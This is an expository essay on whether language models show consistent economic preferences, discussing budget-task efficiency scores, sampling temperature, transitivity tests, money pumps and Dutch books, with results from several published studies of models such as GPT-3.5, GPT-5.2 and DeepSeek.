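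Chen and colleagues suggest that "50-50 split" is common in texts about dividing things, and that the model falls back on the midpoint when a task is unfamiliar. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always split its points 50-50 between the goods would score 1 and buy relatively more of a good whenever its relative price fell, giving a correlation of −1.

Switching between rules would explain more. Suppose that in one round a dollar costs the agent 1.25 points for itself and 5 for the stranger, and it equalises the payouts at 16 dollars each. In a later round, a dollar costs 2 points for either person, and the agent takes 50 dollars and leaves the stranger nothing. The 50/0 split would have cost only 62.5 points in the first round, and the equal split only 64 in the second. Either rule would score 1 if the agent kept to it, but the two choices together score 0.64. Fair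 and selfish answers are both common in writing about sharing, which may be why scores fell most on the sharing task. This is a guess, and checking it would require going through the model's answers round by round.

A list of payouts shows no exchange rates, so a model can't follow the rule of splitting in proportion to them. Given such a list, GPT-3.5 chose all of one good far more often, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it tended to pick the first or last option. People's scores fell by only about 0.01 with the same list, so the limited set of options was probably not the main problem.

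### Economics learned from text

A third explanation is that models have learned economics from their training data, which presumably includes textbooks that explain budget lines, advice to spread investments, and instructions from published experiments much like these. A model could have learned from these texts to buy more of a good when it is cheap, and could apply this rule whenever a question looks like economics.

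This would explain the pattern across formats. Many published experiments use the standard wording, and Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was trained on too little text with the alternatives. Larger models have learned more, and they can handle lists of options that GPT-3.5 handled poorly. A model could also have learned the proportional rule from text, as a reasonable way to divide things.

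A model may have learned anything from a few stock answers to a method that works on any budget. GPT-3.5 had evidently not learned a general method, since it could convert the reversed prices when asked but didn't choose as if it had converted them. GPT-4o may have learned one, but in another part of Wang and colleagues' study, it gave away exactly half the money in all 100 runs of a game about sharing. DeepSeek contributed exactly half its money to a common fund every time, and opened exactly 50 of 100 boxes in a game about risk. Choosing half could reflect a preference, but it is also what one would expect from a model that relies on stock answers.

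A model that reasons at length before answering could apply learned economics in another way, by writing down a utility function, solving for the best bundle and reporting it. If it used the same function in every round, it would necessarily score 1. Its behavior in the next conversation would depend on which function it wrote down there.

Developers could also train a model directly to score well. Andrews proposes using 1 minus the score as a training penalty. If that worked, a high score would show that the training had succeeded on budget tasks, but would be weaker evidence about anything else.

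The evidence suggests that GPT-3.5's scores come from a learned habit that works with familiar wording. Its estimated preferences were almost the same for goods that have nothing in common, and describing the budgets in a different but equivalent way disrupted its choices. Stable preferences explain neither fact well. It is unclear whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek also rely on a learned habit, because their scores held up when Wang and colleagues changed the format, and nobody seems to have published the tests that would settle the question.

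### Telling the explanations apart

Those tests would take little effort to run. The easiest is to change the units. The standard rates are 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point, and a researcher could write the second as 20 cents. An agent with preferences over money should answer as before, and so should one that draws on knowledge of economics. An agent that splits its points in proportion to the numbers would compare 0.8 with 20 and put 96 of its 100 points into the second asset.

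Andrews suggests a more general version, in which the researcher writes the formal problem first, generates several descriptions of it, and counts any contradiction between the answers as a violation. A model that is consistent within each wording but gives incompatible answers across them would then no longer earn a perfect score.

The choice of goods can also help show whether an agent is following the proportional rule. Left and right shoes are only useful in pairs. If a point buys 0.8 left shoes or 0.2 right shoes, a sensible buyer spends 20 points on left shoes and 80 on right ones, and gets 16 pairs. An agent following the proportional rule buys 64 left shoes and 4 right shoes. With two identical brands of bottled water, a sensible buyer spends all the points on the brand that gives more bottles per point. An agent with real preferences, or a good understanding of other people's, should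 therefore show very different curvatures for shoes and water. A curvature near 0.5 for both would suggest that the agent is using the rule.

A model can hardly have a settled preference between two made-up minerals with no stated use, so invented goods can test whether its score depends on such preferences. If it still scores 1, with the same weight and curvature as for meat and tomatoes, the score comes from the way it handles such questions. Erratic choices would instead suggest that knowledge of the real goods had contributed to its score.

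A disguised task presents a budget problem without economic terms. For example, a researcher might describe an editor who has 100 minutes and can check 0.8 pages a minute of one manuscript or 0.2 pages a minute of another, without mentioning points, prices or allocation. A model that relies on recognising the experiment should do worse on this task than one that can work out the trade-off.

Unusual budget shapes are harder to handle with a formula learned for straight budget lines. Suppose an agent has 100 points to spend, and a point buys 0.8 units of A for the first 50 points and only 0.1 after that, while B stays at 0.2. An agent that maximises √x₁ + √x₂ stops buying A at 50 points and gets 40 units of A and 10 of B. An agent that uses the formula splits its points 80 to 20, in proportion to the opening rates, and gets 43 units of A and 4 of B, which is worse under the same utility function.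 This bent budget line distinguishes the two agents, whose choices were indistinguishable on 25 straight ones.

### Whether a rule would do as well as a preference

Someone might reply that none of this matters for money pumps, because exploitation loss depends on what an agent does. An agent that always chooses as if it were maximising √x₁ + √x₂ is as safe as one that really wants to maximise it. If a model has learned a good rule and applies it everywhere, it is as consistent as a preference could make it. Economists apply GARP to shoppers without claiming to know what the shoppers are thinking, and it would be odd to demand more of a machine.

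The reply is correct if "everywhere" is true. The proportional rule is consistent within each wording but not across wordings, and a seller can choose how to quote prices. Suppose the seller first quotes 1.25 points for a unit of A and 5 for a unit of B. The rule buys 16 of each. The seller then quotes new prices as units per point, 0.5 of A or 0.25 of B, and the rule buys 33⅓ of A and 8⅓ of B. The second bundle would have cost 83⅓ points at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost 96 at the second prices. These choices violate GARP, and the arbitrageur described earlier could take 20⅔ of the 200 points spent, or about 10 percent, from an agent that scores 1 in either wording alone.

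A rule for dividing budgets also doesn't apply to swaps, which involve no budget. An agent that values bundles by √x₁ + √x₂ and holds 64 units of A and 4 of B can judge any swap. It would refuse to trade its bundle for 16 of each, which would lower its utility from 10 to 8, but would accept 36 of A and 25 of B, which would raise it to 11. The proportional rule doesn't determine whether to accept either offer. An agent that scored 1 on budget tasks by following that rule would have to judge swaps in some other way, and its score gives no information about how.

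## Random choice, sampling temperature and measured consistency

The agents in the examples so far always gave the same answer to the same question, but language models often don't. The software that runs a model usually picks each word partly at random, so an agent that refuses a bad swap now may accept it a minute later, even though its preferences haven't changed.

### How a model picks a word

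At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and τ is the temperature. Suppose an agent must answer yes or no to a losing swap, and the logit for "no" is higher by 2.2. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favor of "no" are e^2.2 to 1, or about 9 to 1, so the agent accepts the swap 10 percent of the time. At 0.5 it accepts about 1 percent of the time, and at 2 about 25 percent. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

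*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that drawing a token from this formula is the same as picking the token with the highest uᵢ + τεᵢ, where each εᵢ is an independent random draw from a fixed bell-like distribution. Economists call this a random utility model and have used it since the 1970s to describe people's choices. So when a model answers one fixed question with one token, it behaves exactly like an agent with a stable ranking and some noise, whose size depends on the temperature.

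The proof treats the logits as fixed, but they can change when a seller rewords an offer. The same study found that moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one asset to another. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and the models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The changes affected choices mainly when the model was close to indifferent.

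### Why the budget score hardly notices

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests of GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 and repeated them at 0.5 and 1. The efficiency scores hardly changed. The model's average response to prices didn't change significantly either, although its fitted preferences varied more from run to run.

Part of the reason is probably that small errors have little effect on budget-task scores. In the earlier pair of rounds, with prices of (1, 2) and (2, 1) and a budget of 100, an agent that maximises √x₁ + √x₂ spends about 67 on the cheaper good each time. To violate GARP, it would have to spend less than 33⅓ on the cheaper good in both rounds, which is a large error to make twice. If the prices in the two rounds are nearly the same, a small error can cause a violation, but then the two bundles also cost nearly the same and the score barely falls. With a yes-or-no offer, any error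 reverses the answer.

Chen and colleagues also excluded invalid answers, in which the model didn't answer the question, from the scores. These made up 4.7 percent of answers at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 percent at a temperature of 1. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of choices, but if a shopping agent gives an unusable answer during a negotiation, its losses will depend on whether the software asks again, ends the negotiation or falls back on a default.

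### What temperature 0 hides

At temperature 0, an agent that leans 51 to 49 towards an option gives the same answer as one that leans 99 to 1. Asking again won't reveal the difference, because each agent will normally repeat its answer. But a small change in wording can change the first agent's answer and probably won't change the second's.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two wrongful acts was worse. They gave each model six sets of seven acts and presented all 21 pairs in each set in both orders.

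Swapping the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions where no ranking fitted, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked a driver who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven, but with each pair reversed, the driver came second from the bottom. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results matched in only three of six sets. These changes were not sampling noise, so setting the temperature to 0 would not have removed them. The questions were moral ones, and people's moral judgments also shift with order, but a seller can also choose which of two goods to mention first.

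### Noise, mixtures and cycles

Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, once each. It may have a stable ranking and have made a mistake. If it ranks them A, B, C and each answer goes against the ranking with probability 0.2, its three answers will form a cycle 16 percent of the time.

Or the agent may have several rankings and draw one each time it answers. It might look for the lowest price in one run and the best quality in another, and be perfectly consistent within each. The remaining possibility is a true cycle, in which the agent would give the same three answers on nearly every repeat.

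Counting cycles among single answers can't separate these cases. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports how often models used as judges broke transitivity: 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. The agent that slips 20 percent of the time would break transitivity more often than any of them, even though its ranking is stable.

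Researchers therefore ask each question many times, in fresh contexts, and record how often the agent picks each option. P(AB) is the share of times it picks A over B. Tests of consistency rely mainly on two conditions on these shares.

Weak stochastic transitivity applies the ordinary transitivity rule to majority choices. If P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, P(AC) must be too. When this holds for all the options, a single ranking fits the agent's majority choices.

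The other condition tests whether some mixture of rankings could have produced the answers:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

Any single ranking satisfies this inequality. Each comparison counts as 1 if the ranking satisfies it and 0 if not. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it fails either of the first two comparisons, the total is at most 1. An average over many rankings therefore can't exceed 1 either. For up to five options, applying the inequality to every ordered triple is a complete test. For seven options it isn't, so Wasson and colleagues had a computer check whether any weighting of all 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the shares. They call this general version a random utility model too, because an agent whose utilities fluctuate in any way is drawing from a mixture of rankings.

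| P(AB), P(BC), P(AC) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | Holds | Possible | Noise around A, B, C |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fails | Possible | Several rankings |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Holds | Impossible | One ranking, with a special problem comparing A and C |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Fails | Impossible | True cycle |

The middle rows come from Wasson and colleagues, who use them to show that neither condition implies the other. A researcher who runs only one of the tests could therefore mistake a mixture for a cycle, or miss a contradiction that no mixture explains.

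### The transitivity benchmark and its successors

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied both conditions to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models chose between gambles from experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of 5 dollars or an 8/24 chance of 4.75 dollars. The gambles came in five sets of five. Each model saw every pair within a set in both orders, with six ways of writing the numbers and ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models.

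For each model, set and format, the researchers compared each transitivity condition with an unrestricted alternative, which gave 600 comparisons. Only 11 produced substantial evidence against transitivity, one against weak stochastic transitivity and ten against the mixture condition. All 11 came from versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from questions with the odds as percentages and a dollar sign before the prize.

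An agent that picks at random would also pass, because every share would be 0.5, which satisfies both conditions. Song and colleagues also pooled the two orders of each question, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would get exactly 0.5 for every pair. The untuned models never failed, possibly because they had no preferences to contradict. The conditions do exclude most other patterns. With five options, only 12 percent of all possible patterns satisfy the weak condition and 5 percent fit a mixture.

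Wasson and colleagues later showed how much pooling can change the results. When they analyzed each set and order separately, the choices satisfied the weak condition in 36 of 60 cases and fitted a mixture of rankings in 13. The choices followed one ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in only eight cases, six of them from GPT-5.2. When they averaged each model's probabilities over all its sets and orders, four of the five models passed both tests, and their rankings were nearly the same. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the model's separate results.

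The mixture test is harsh on confident models because it uses exact probabilities. Shares of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.99 give a value of 1.008 and fail, although the violation is too small to matter to a trader. The 24 failures of the weak condition are more worrying because, in each of those sets, the model's majority choices form a cycle among at least three acts. At temperature 0, the model would therefore choose in a cycle.

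In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found more support for mixtures. They repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If the answers came from one ranking plus independent noise, P(AC) should be at least as large as both P(AB) and P(BC) whenever those two are at least one half. The models broke this rule far more often than noise would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted unseen answers better than a single ranking, mainly for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

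A mixture of rankings may reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest American city in two of its rankings, which together accounted for 41 percent of its answers, and as 41st in its main one. The model was confused about Denver in two stable ways. A seller could benefit from the same kind of confusion when an agent only partly knows a relevant fact, such as what a used snowboard is worth.

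Repeating one question is not enough to find these problems. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the consistency-testing package PrefGraph, reports that only 8 to 12 percent of menus produced mixed answers over 20 repeats, although choices from different menus contradicted one another. This evidence is weak, but it agrees with what Wasson and colleagues found by reading the probabilities.

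### Models that reason first

Song and colleagues, Wasson and colleagues and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* all required an answer in one token, without any reasoning. When a model reasons first, most of the randomness is in the reasoning. Once it has written that a swap costs money and gains nothing, the probability of "no" may be almost 1. In another run, it might begin with the seller's praise for the bicycle, and the probability of "yes" may end up just as high. The probability of the final token is then a very poor measure of how often the agent would accept, and a researcher has to repeat the whole run to estimate that.

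More reasoning is associated with better compliance with the expected utility axioms, as noted earlier, but it doesn't eliminate inconsistency. Andrews cites a study that found substantial contradictions in the probability forecasts of models that reason at length. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a forum post on preference reversals, advises against relying on the highest reasoning settings alone to prevent them. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which was trained to reason, had the most divided preferences of all the models that Chawla and colleagues tested. Describing its choices on the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted rankings, close to the maximum of five that the analysis allowed, while Gemma 4 31B's choices took one. Both models are small by late 2026 standards. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices in their test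 more transitive.

### What noise costs in sequence

Return to the agent that accepts a losing swap 10 percent of the time. Suppose it faces 200 such offers and each accepted swap costs it 1 percent of its initial stake. It accepts 20 on average, so its expected loss is

200 × 0.10 × 1% = 20%

of what it started with. In about 95 percent of runs, the loss will be somewhere between 12 and 28 percent. The agent's preferences contain no cycle, and nine times out of ten it does what they recommend. A noiseless agent with the same tastes would refuse every offer, so the whole 20 percent counts as exploitation loss. Strictly speaking it isn't a money pump, because the agent prefers to refuse each swap and no loss is certain.

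The loss builds up because the seller offers only swaps that favour the seller. The agent's only possible mistake is to accept one, and each mistake costs it money. In a budget test, by contrast, an agent that errs at random will sometimes buy too much of a good and sometimes too little.

A seller can also repeat an offer. After seven tries, the chance that the agent has accepted at least once is 52 percent, and after 22 it is 90 percent. If the seller notices that the agent accepts one kind of swap 30 percent of the time and makes only that offer, the expected loss over 200 offers rises to 60 percent.

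A test of 25 questions can do neither of these things, and it is also too short to find rare slips. An agent that slips once in a hundred answers has a 78 percent chance of answering all 25 questions without a slip. A seller who made that agent 2,000 offers could expect to collect 20 fees.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut the first agent's expected loss from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent, and a temperature of 0 would eliminate it. But this works only because the agent is more likely to refuse a losing swap than to accept it. An agent that leans 51 to 49 towards accepting does so about half the time at a temperature of 1, but at 0 it accepts every time and would lose its entire stake after 100 offers.

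### Goldstein's argument that models must be exploitable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks the problem is more fundamental than noise. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any system that picks its words by their probability must have intransitive preferences, so a trader can use a money pump against it.

He assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that its answers to differently worded questions all derive from one set of probabilities for the underlying claims. He also assumes that the model is uncertain what it prefers. His example gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore picks A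 over B, B over C and C over A, and will pay a small price for each swap.

These shares are in the second row of the table, and the majorities form a cycle, as they did in the earlier company board example.

Uncertainty alone doesn't produce this result, though. If one ranking has more than half the probability, greedy decoding follows it in every comparison, so the choices are consistent. Goldstein's argument applies only if the model spreads its probability over enough rankings, and whether real models do so is an empirical question. Wasson and colleagues found transitive majorities in 36 of the 60 sets they tested.

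Goldstein expects uncertainty to persist because training penalises a model for extreme predictions about text. That is a fair description of a model that only predicts text, but developers then train their models further to give answers that people prefer. Goldstein treats this further training as irrelevant to his argument, yet it can make a model very sure of its choice. GPT-5.2 gave at least 90 percent to the favoured answer on all 21 pairs in half of its sets. Real models also don't meet the assumption of semantic coherence, as the effect of swapping the order shows. Goldstein's argument is about ideal models, and he accepts that such a model could escape his result by giving up this coherence, for example by letting its choice between A and C depend on how it would choose in the other two pairs. He thinks that it would then probably predict text less accurately.

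Deterministic decoding makes the pump in his example more reliable. A model that samples at these probabilities accepts all three swaps only about 22 percent of the time, while a greedy one always does. However, sampling makes more models vulnerable. A model can be pumped if it switches between just two rankings, because it can use one when it compares A with B and B with C, and the other when it compares A with C.

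The argument is much weaker when a model reasons before choosing. Goldstein contrasts choosing the most likely continuation with choosing the action that has the highest expected value. But a model can write down a value for each option and compare them, and the most likely next word is then the name of the option with the highest value. If it writes the same values in every run, its choices don't form a cycle. If the values change between runs, the model is again drawing from a mixture of rankings, and the sampling version of the argument applies.

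Goldstein also concedes that his result holds only when each question starts a fresh conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, much as a resolute chooser would, and he sees no reason in principle why it couldn't be coherent within that conversation. An agent that haggles in one continuous context can therefore avoid the result in this way, but a service that starts a new context for every offer can't.

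Developers could also sample several answers and take a majority vote, which works well against noise. If the agent with the 10 percent error rate votes five times on each offer, it accepts less than 1 percent of losing swaps, and its expected loss falls from 20 percent to 1.7 percent. But voting makes the problem worse for Goldstein's mixture, because the majority preferences form a cycle and voting makes the model follow them more often. With 101 votes on each swap, the model would accept about 98 percent of the time.

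It would be safer to have the model score every option over several runs and choose the option with the highest average score. Averages can always be ranked, so they can't form a cycle. The developer would have to store the averages and reuse them for every offer, since new samples could reverse the order of two nearly tied options. A seller could charge for the swap each time that happened.

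## Is consistency general or specific to a task?

Averaging a model's scores can remove contradictions among the options a developer chose to average. It may not affect the model's other choices if consistency is specific to a task rather than general.

Consistency might be a general trait, somewhat like numeracy in people. A model that divides budgets consistently would then be drawing on a general ability to weigh options, which it would also use for bets, prices and swaps. Or consistency might be a collection of separate skills, so that a model could handle budgets well and swaps badly.

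High scores on every test would fit either hypothesis, so to tell the two apart, researchers have to compare models across tests. If consistency is general, a model that beats another on one test should usually beat it on the next, and a change that helps with one kind of choice should help with others. If it is specific to a task, neither pattern should appear. The modest claim, that models with higher budget scores lose less in trade, depends on the ranking carrying over from budget tests to trade.

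### The case for a general trait

The broadest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question named two outcomes and asked which the model preferred. They repeated questions with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each one.

They then fitted what is called a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance of picking x over y is the chance that x gets the higher draw:

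P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a parrot has a mean of 1, a goldfish has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model picks the parrot 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked only about those that an algorithm selected as most informative.

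The fitted means rank all the outcomes in a single order. Under the formula, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, so the fit can't reproduce a cycle, and any cycle in the choices will cause prediction errors. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities' accuracy in predicting choices left out of the fitting rose steadily with model scale. In random triples of outcomes, the rate of cycles fell below 1 percent for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

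These results cover a much wider range of choices than dividing a budget between two goods. They also hold in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven of them on four topics, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices. This accuracy does not establish whether such preferences influence what an agent does.

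Reasoning seems to help with several kinds of consistency, as we would expect if consistency were a general trait. *Sparks of Rationality* tested the four axioms of expected utility separately. For completeness, a model had to give the same answer when the options swapped places. For continuity, it chose between 20 dollars and a gamble that paid either 30 or 10 dollars, as the chance of getting 30 rose in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model would switch only once. The benefit of reasoning mentioned earlier appeared across several model families.

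However, in two of the four tests, continuity and independence, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. One sample question offers a choice between a 67 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 67 percent chance of 20 dollars, with 10 dollars otherwise in both cases. A model can pass by following the instruction and noticing which prize is larger, without any stable preference of its own.

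The same paper also found a reversed endowment effect in experiments that focused on the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, which good compliance with the axioms apparently didn't prevent. People usually ask more to give up a mug than they would pay to get it. An agent with the opposite pattern would pay more than it would ask, so a trader could sell the agent a mug and buy it back at a profit.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models with questionnaires and games from six fields. Models that scored well in one field mostly scored well in the others, which again suggests a general trait. The games were an exception. GPT-4 was among the best models elsewhere but did worse than people in the games, and only text-bison, an older Google model, did better than people. A model has to anticipate the other player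 in these games, just as it has to anticipate the seller when it haggles.

### What a good fit can hide

A single ranking can predict nearly all of an agent's choices even if the agent's preferences contain many cycles. Suppose an agent sorts 498 of the 500 outcomes into 166 groups of three. It ranks the groups consistently, but its preferences within each group form a cycle. The best single ranking gets one pair wrong in each group and every other pair right, which is 166 errors in 124,750 pairs, or 99.9 percent accuracy. A seller who knew the groups would still have 166 money pumps.

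Real models probably don't look like this, but low cycle rates need to be interpreted with similar care. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 0.1 percent cycle rate would mean roughly 20,700 cycles. Some would be random slips, but a seller needs only one real cycle to run a money pump. A good utility fit therefore supports the modest claim much better than the strong one.

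Two outcomes picked at random are also often easy to compare. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) made the comparisons harder by varying outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions with less of whatever made it attractive and three with more, forming a ladder of seven rungs. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the rungs were in the right order. The 100 ladders that passed were given to 16 model configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off.

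Each model compared every rung with 30 statements from outside the ladder, making each comparison 20 times. It should choose a higher rung over a given outside statement at least as often as a lower one. If its choice rate dropped anywhere going up the seven rungs, the model failed for that ladder and statement.

When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average, but they passed the harder test in only 59.5 percent of cases. Pass rates ranged from 10.1 percent for a version of GLM-4.5 with only its initial training to 80.1 percent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on direct comparisons, at 99.4 percent, but passed the harder test only 58.6 percent of the time. The far smaller Llama-3.1-8B passed slightly more often, and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3 percent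 of the time.

Not every failure in this test would let a trader profit, but the pass rate counts all failures equally. Suppose a model chooses rung 4 over a rival 90 percent of the time and rung 5 over the same rival 80 percent of the time. The model fails the test, but its majority choices contain no cycle. If it chose rung 5 over the rival only 30 percent of the time, it would usually prefer rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to the rival, and the rival to rung 5, and a trader could profit from that cycle.

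The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chose the rival would pass. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choice rates hardly changed from rung to rung. So Ajayi and colleagues have good evidence that the earlier studies overstated coherence, but their pass rates don't measure how exploitable the models are.

Their results on reasoning are mixed too. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 41.3 to 58.6 percent but lowered that of GLM-4.5's chat version from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. GPT-5.4's improvement also varied by topic. Its pass rate rose from 56 to 90 percent on statements about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent on statements about religion. A single capacity for consistency would not explain why reasoning helped so much more with one topic than the other.

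### Prices and odds that do not add up

An agent can lose money if its answers to two kinds of question contradict each other, even if its answers to each kind are consistent. Suppose a shopping agent says that its user would pay at most 300 dollars for hotel room A and 380 for room B. When it compares the rooms directly, it says that B is worth only 40 more. A trader can sell it B for 380, give it 40 to swap B for A, and buy A back for 300, provided the agent will sell at the price it would have paid. The agent ends up with no room and 40 dollars less than it started with.

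In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements of this kind in six models. The models read a description of a user and estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. Others showed two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times.

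The researchers gave each item the dollar value that best fitted the average answers. No model's answers fitted a single set of values throughout. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different values in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons. In 2 to 12.5 percent, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

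Random sampling is an unlikely explanation because the results are averaged over 15 answers. But Ford and colleagues assume quasilinear utility, and a user with a tight budget could reasonably give answers that break this assumption. The study also has no human comparison, and the prices people say they would pay depend on how a researcher asks.

Beliefs have a similar test that doesn't depend on tastes. Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit some probability distribution, exactly when there is no Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events involving the next day's return, such as a fall of more than one standard deviation. They asked each question in a fresh conversation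 and repeated the exercise for 100 combinations of stock and date.

They then calculated the largest profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee per unit staked. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The arbitrageur buys a third of a unit on each separate range and sells a third of a unit on the combined range. The profit is (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

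Average profits ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. The higher figure is about what an arbitrageur could take from a forecaster who gave both rain and no rain a 70 percent chance.

The researchers studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. When they added questions about what two stocks would do together, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than doubling. Logical links between events raised the profit even when the number of questions stayed the same. Irrelevant remarks from the user had larger effects, increasing it up to tenfold. The largest increases came when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent or expressed optimism, but even mentioning having had coffee that morning increased the profit.

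Randomness explains little of this, since 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. Putting all 14 questions in one message almost eliminated the incoherence.

### Whether models keep their ranks

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 forecasters. In Ford and colleagues' study, it had the second-smallest error of six models on flights, the fourth-smallest on hotels and the fifth-smallest on apartments. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is also in both studies, was less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns but more consistent about all three kinds of price.

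The table makes similar comparisons using other published figures. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Andrews and Sarkar report theirs, and the rest can be calculated from each study's results.

| Study | Measures compared | Models or configurations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Sarkar | Coherence and accuracy of forecasts | 15 | 0.91 |
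| Ford and colleagues | Errors on flights and hotels | 6 | 0.83 |
| Ford and colleagues | Errors on apartments and hotels | 6 | 0.66 |
| Ford and colleagues | Errors on flights and apartments | 6 | 0.31 |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Direct comparisons of rungs and the harder ladder test | 15 | 0.10 |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Utility fit on four topics, average over pairs of topics | 7 | About 0 |

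These correlations are very imprecise because they come from only six or seven models, and the two lowest partly reflect scores that were all close together. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for example, GLM-5.1 had the best fit on animals and the worst on countries, but its accuracies were 95.9 and 89.1 percent. Small differences near the top of a scale often don't replicate, and budget scores have the same problem.

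Consistency also varies within a single kind of question. Wasson and colleagues tested models on moral comparisons in 12 combinations of question set and order. No model's majority choices were transitive in all 12. GPT-5.2 came closest, with transitive majority choices in 10.

A model's preferences may carry over between tasks better than its degree of consistency does. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models from cautious to bold on three tasks. Five kept the same order relative to one another on all three. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest on one task and the most cautious on the other two, so a user who had seen only the task where it was boldest would have badly misjudged how it would handle money in the others.

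The evidence suggests that consistency has a weak general factor and is largely specific to the task. Capable models tend to be more consistent than weak ones, and reasoning usually helps, so a score that separates strong models from weak ones might predict something about their losses. But a ranking of two strong models on one test looks like a poor guide to their ranking on another, even when both tests involve prices. Trading differs from a budget task more than apartment tasks differ from flight tasks, so budget rankings may be an even poorer guide to trading losses.

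### The same question about people

Economists have more direct evidence on whether people's efficiency scores carry over from one task to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares three researchers with the GPT-3.5 budget study, compares laboratory choices with real shopping. The team obtained two years of purchase records from a supermarket chain in southern China, then invited 1,055 of the chain's regular customers to divide tokens between two risky accounts in 22 rounds. Each person had one score from the experiment and another from buying meat and vegetables.

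The two scores were uncorrelated. The result was the same when the researchers replaced the efficiency score with the money pump index or either of two other measures.

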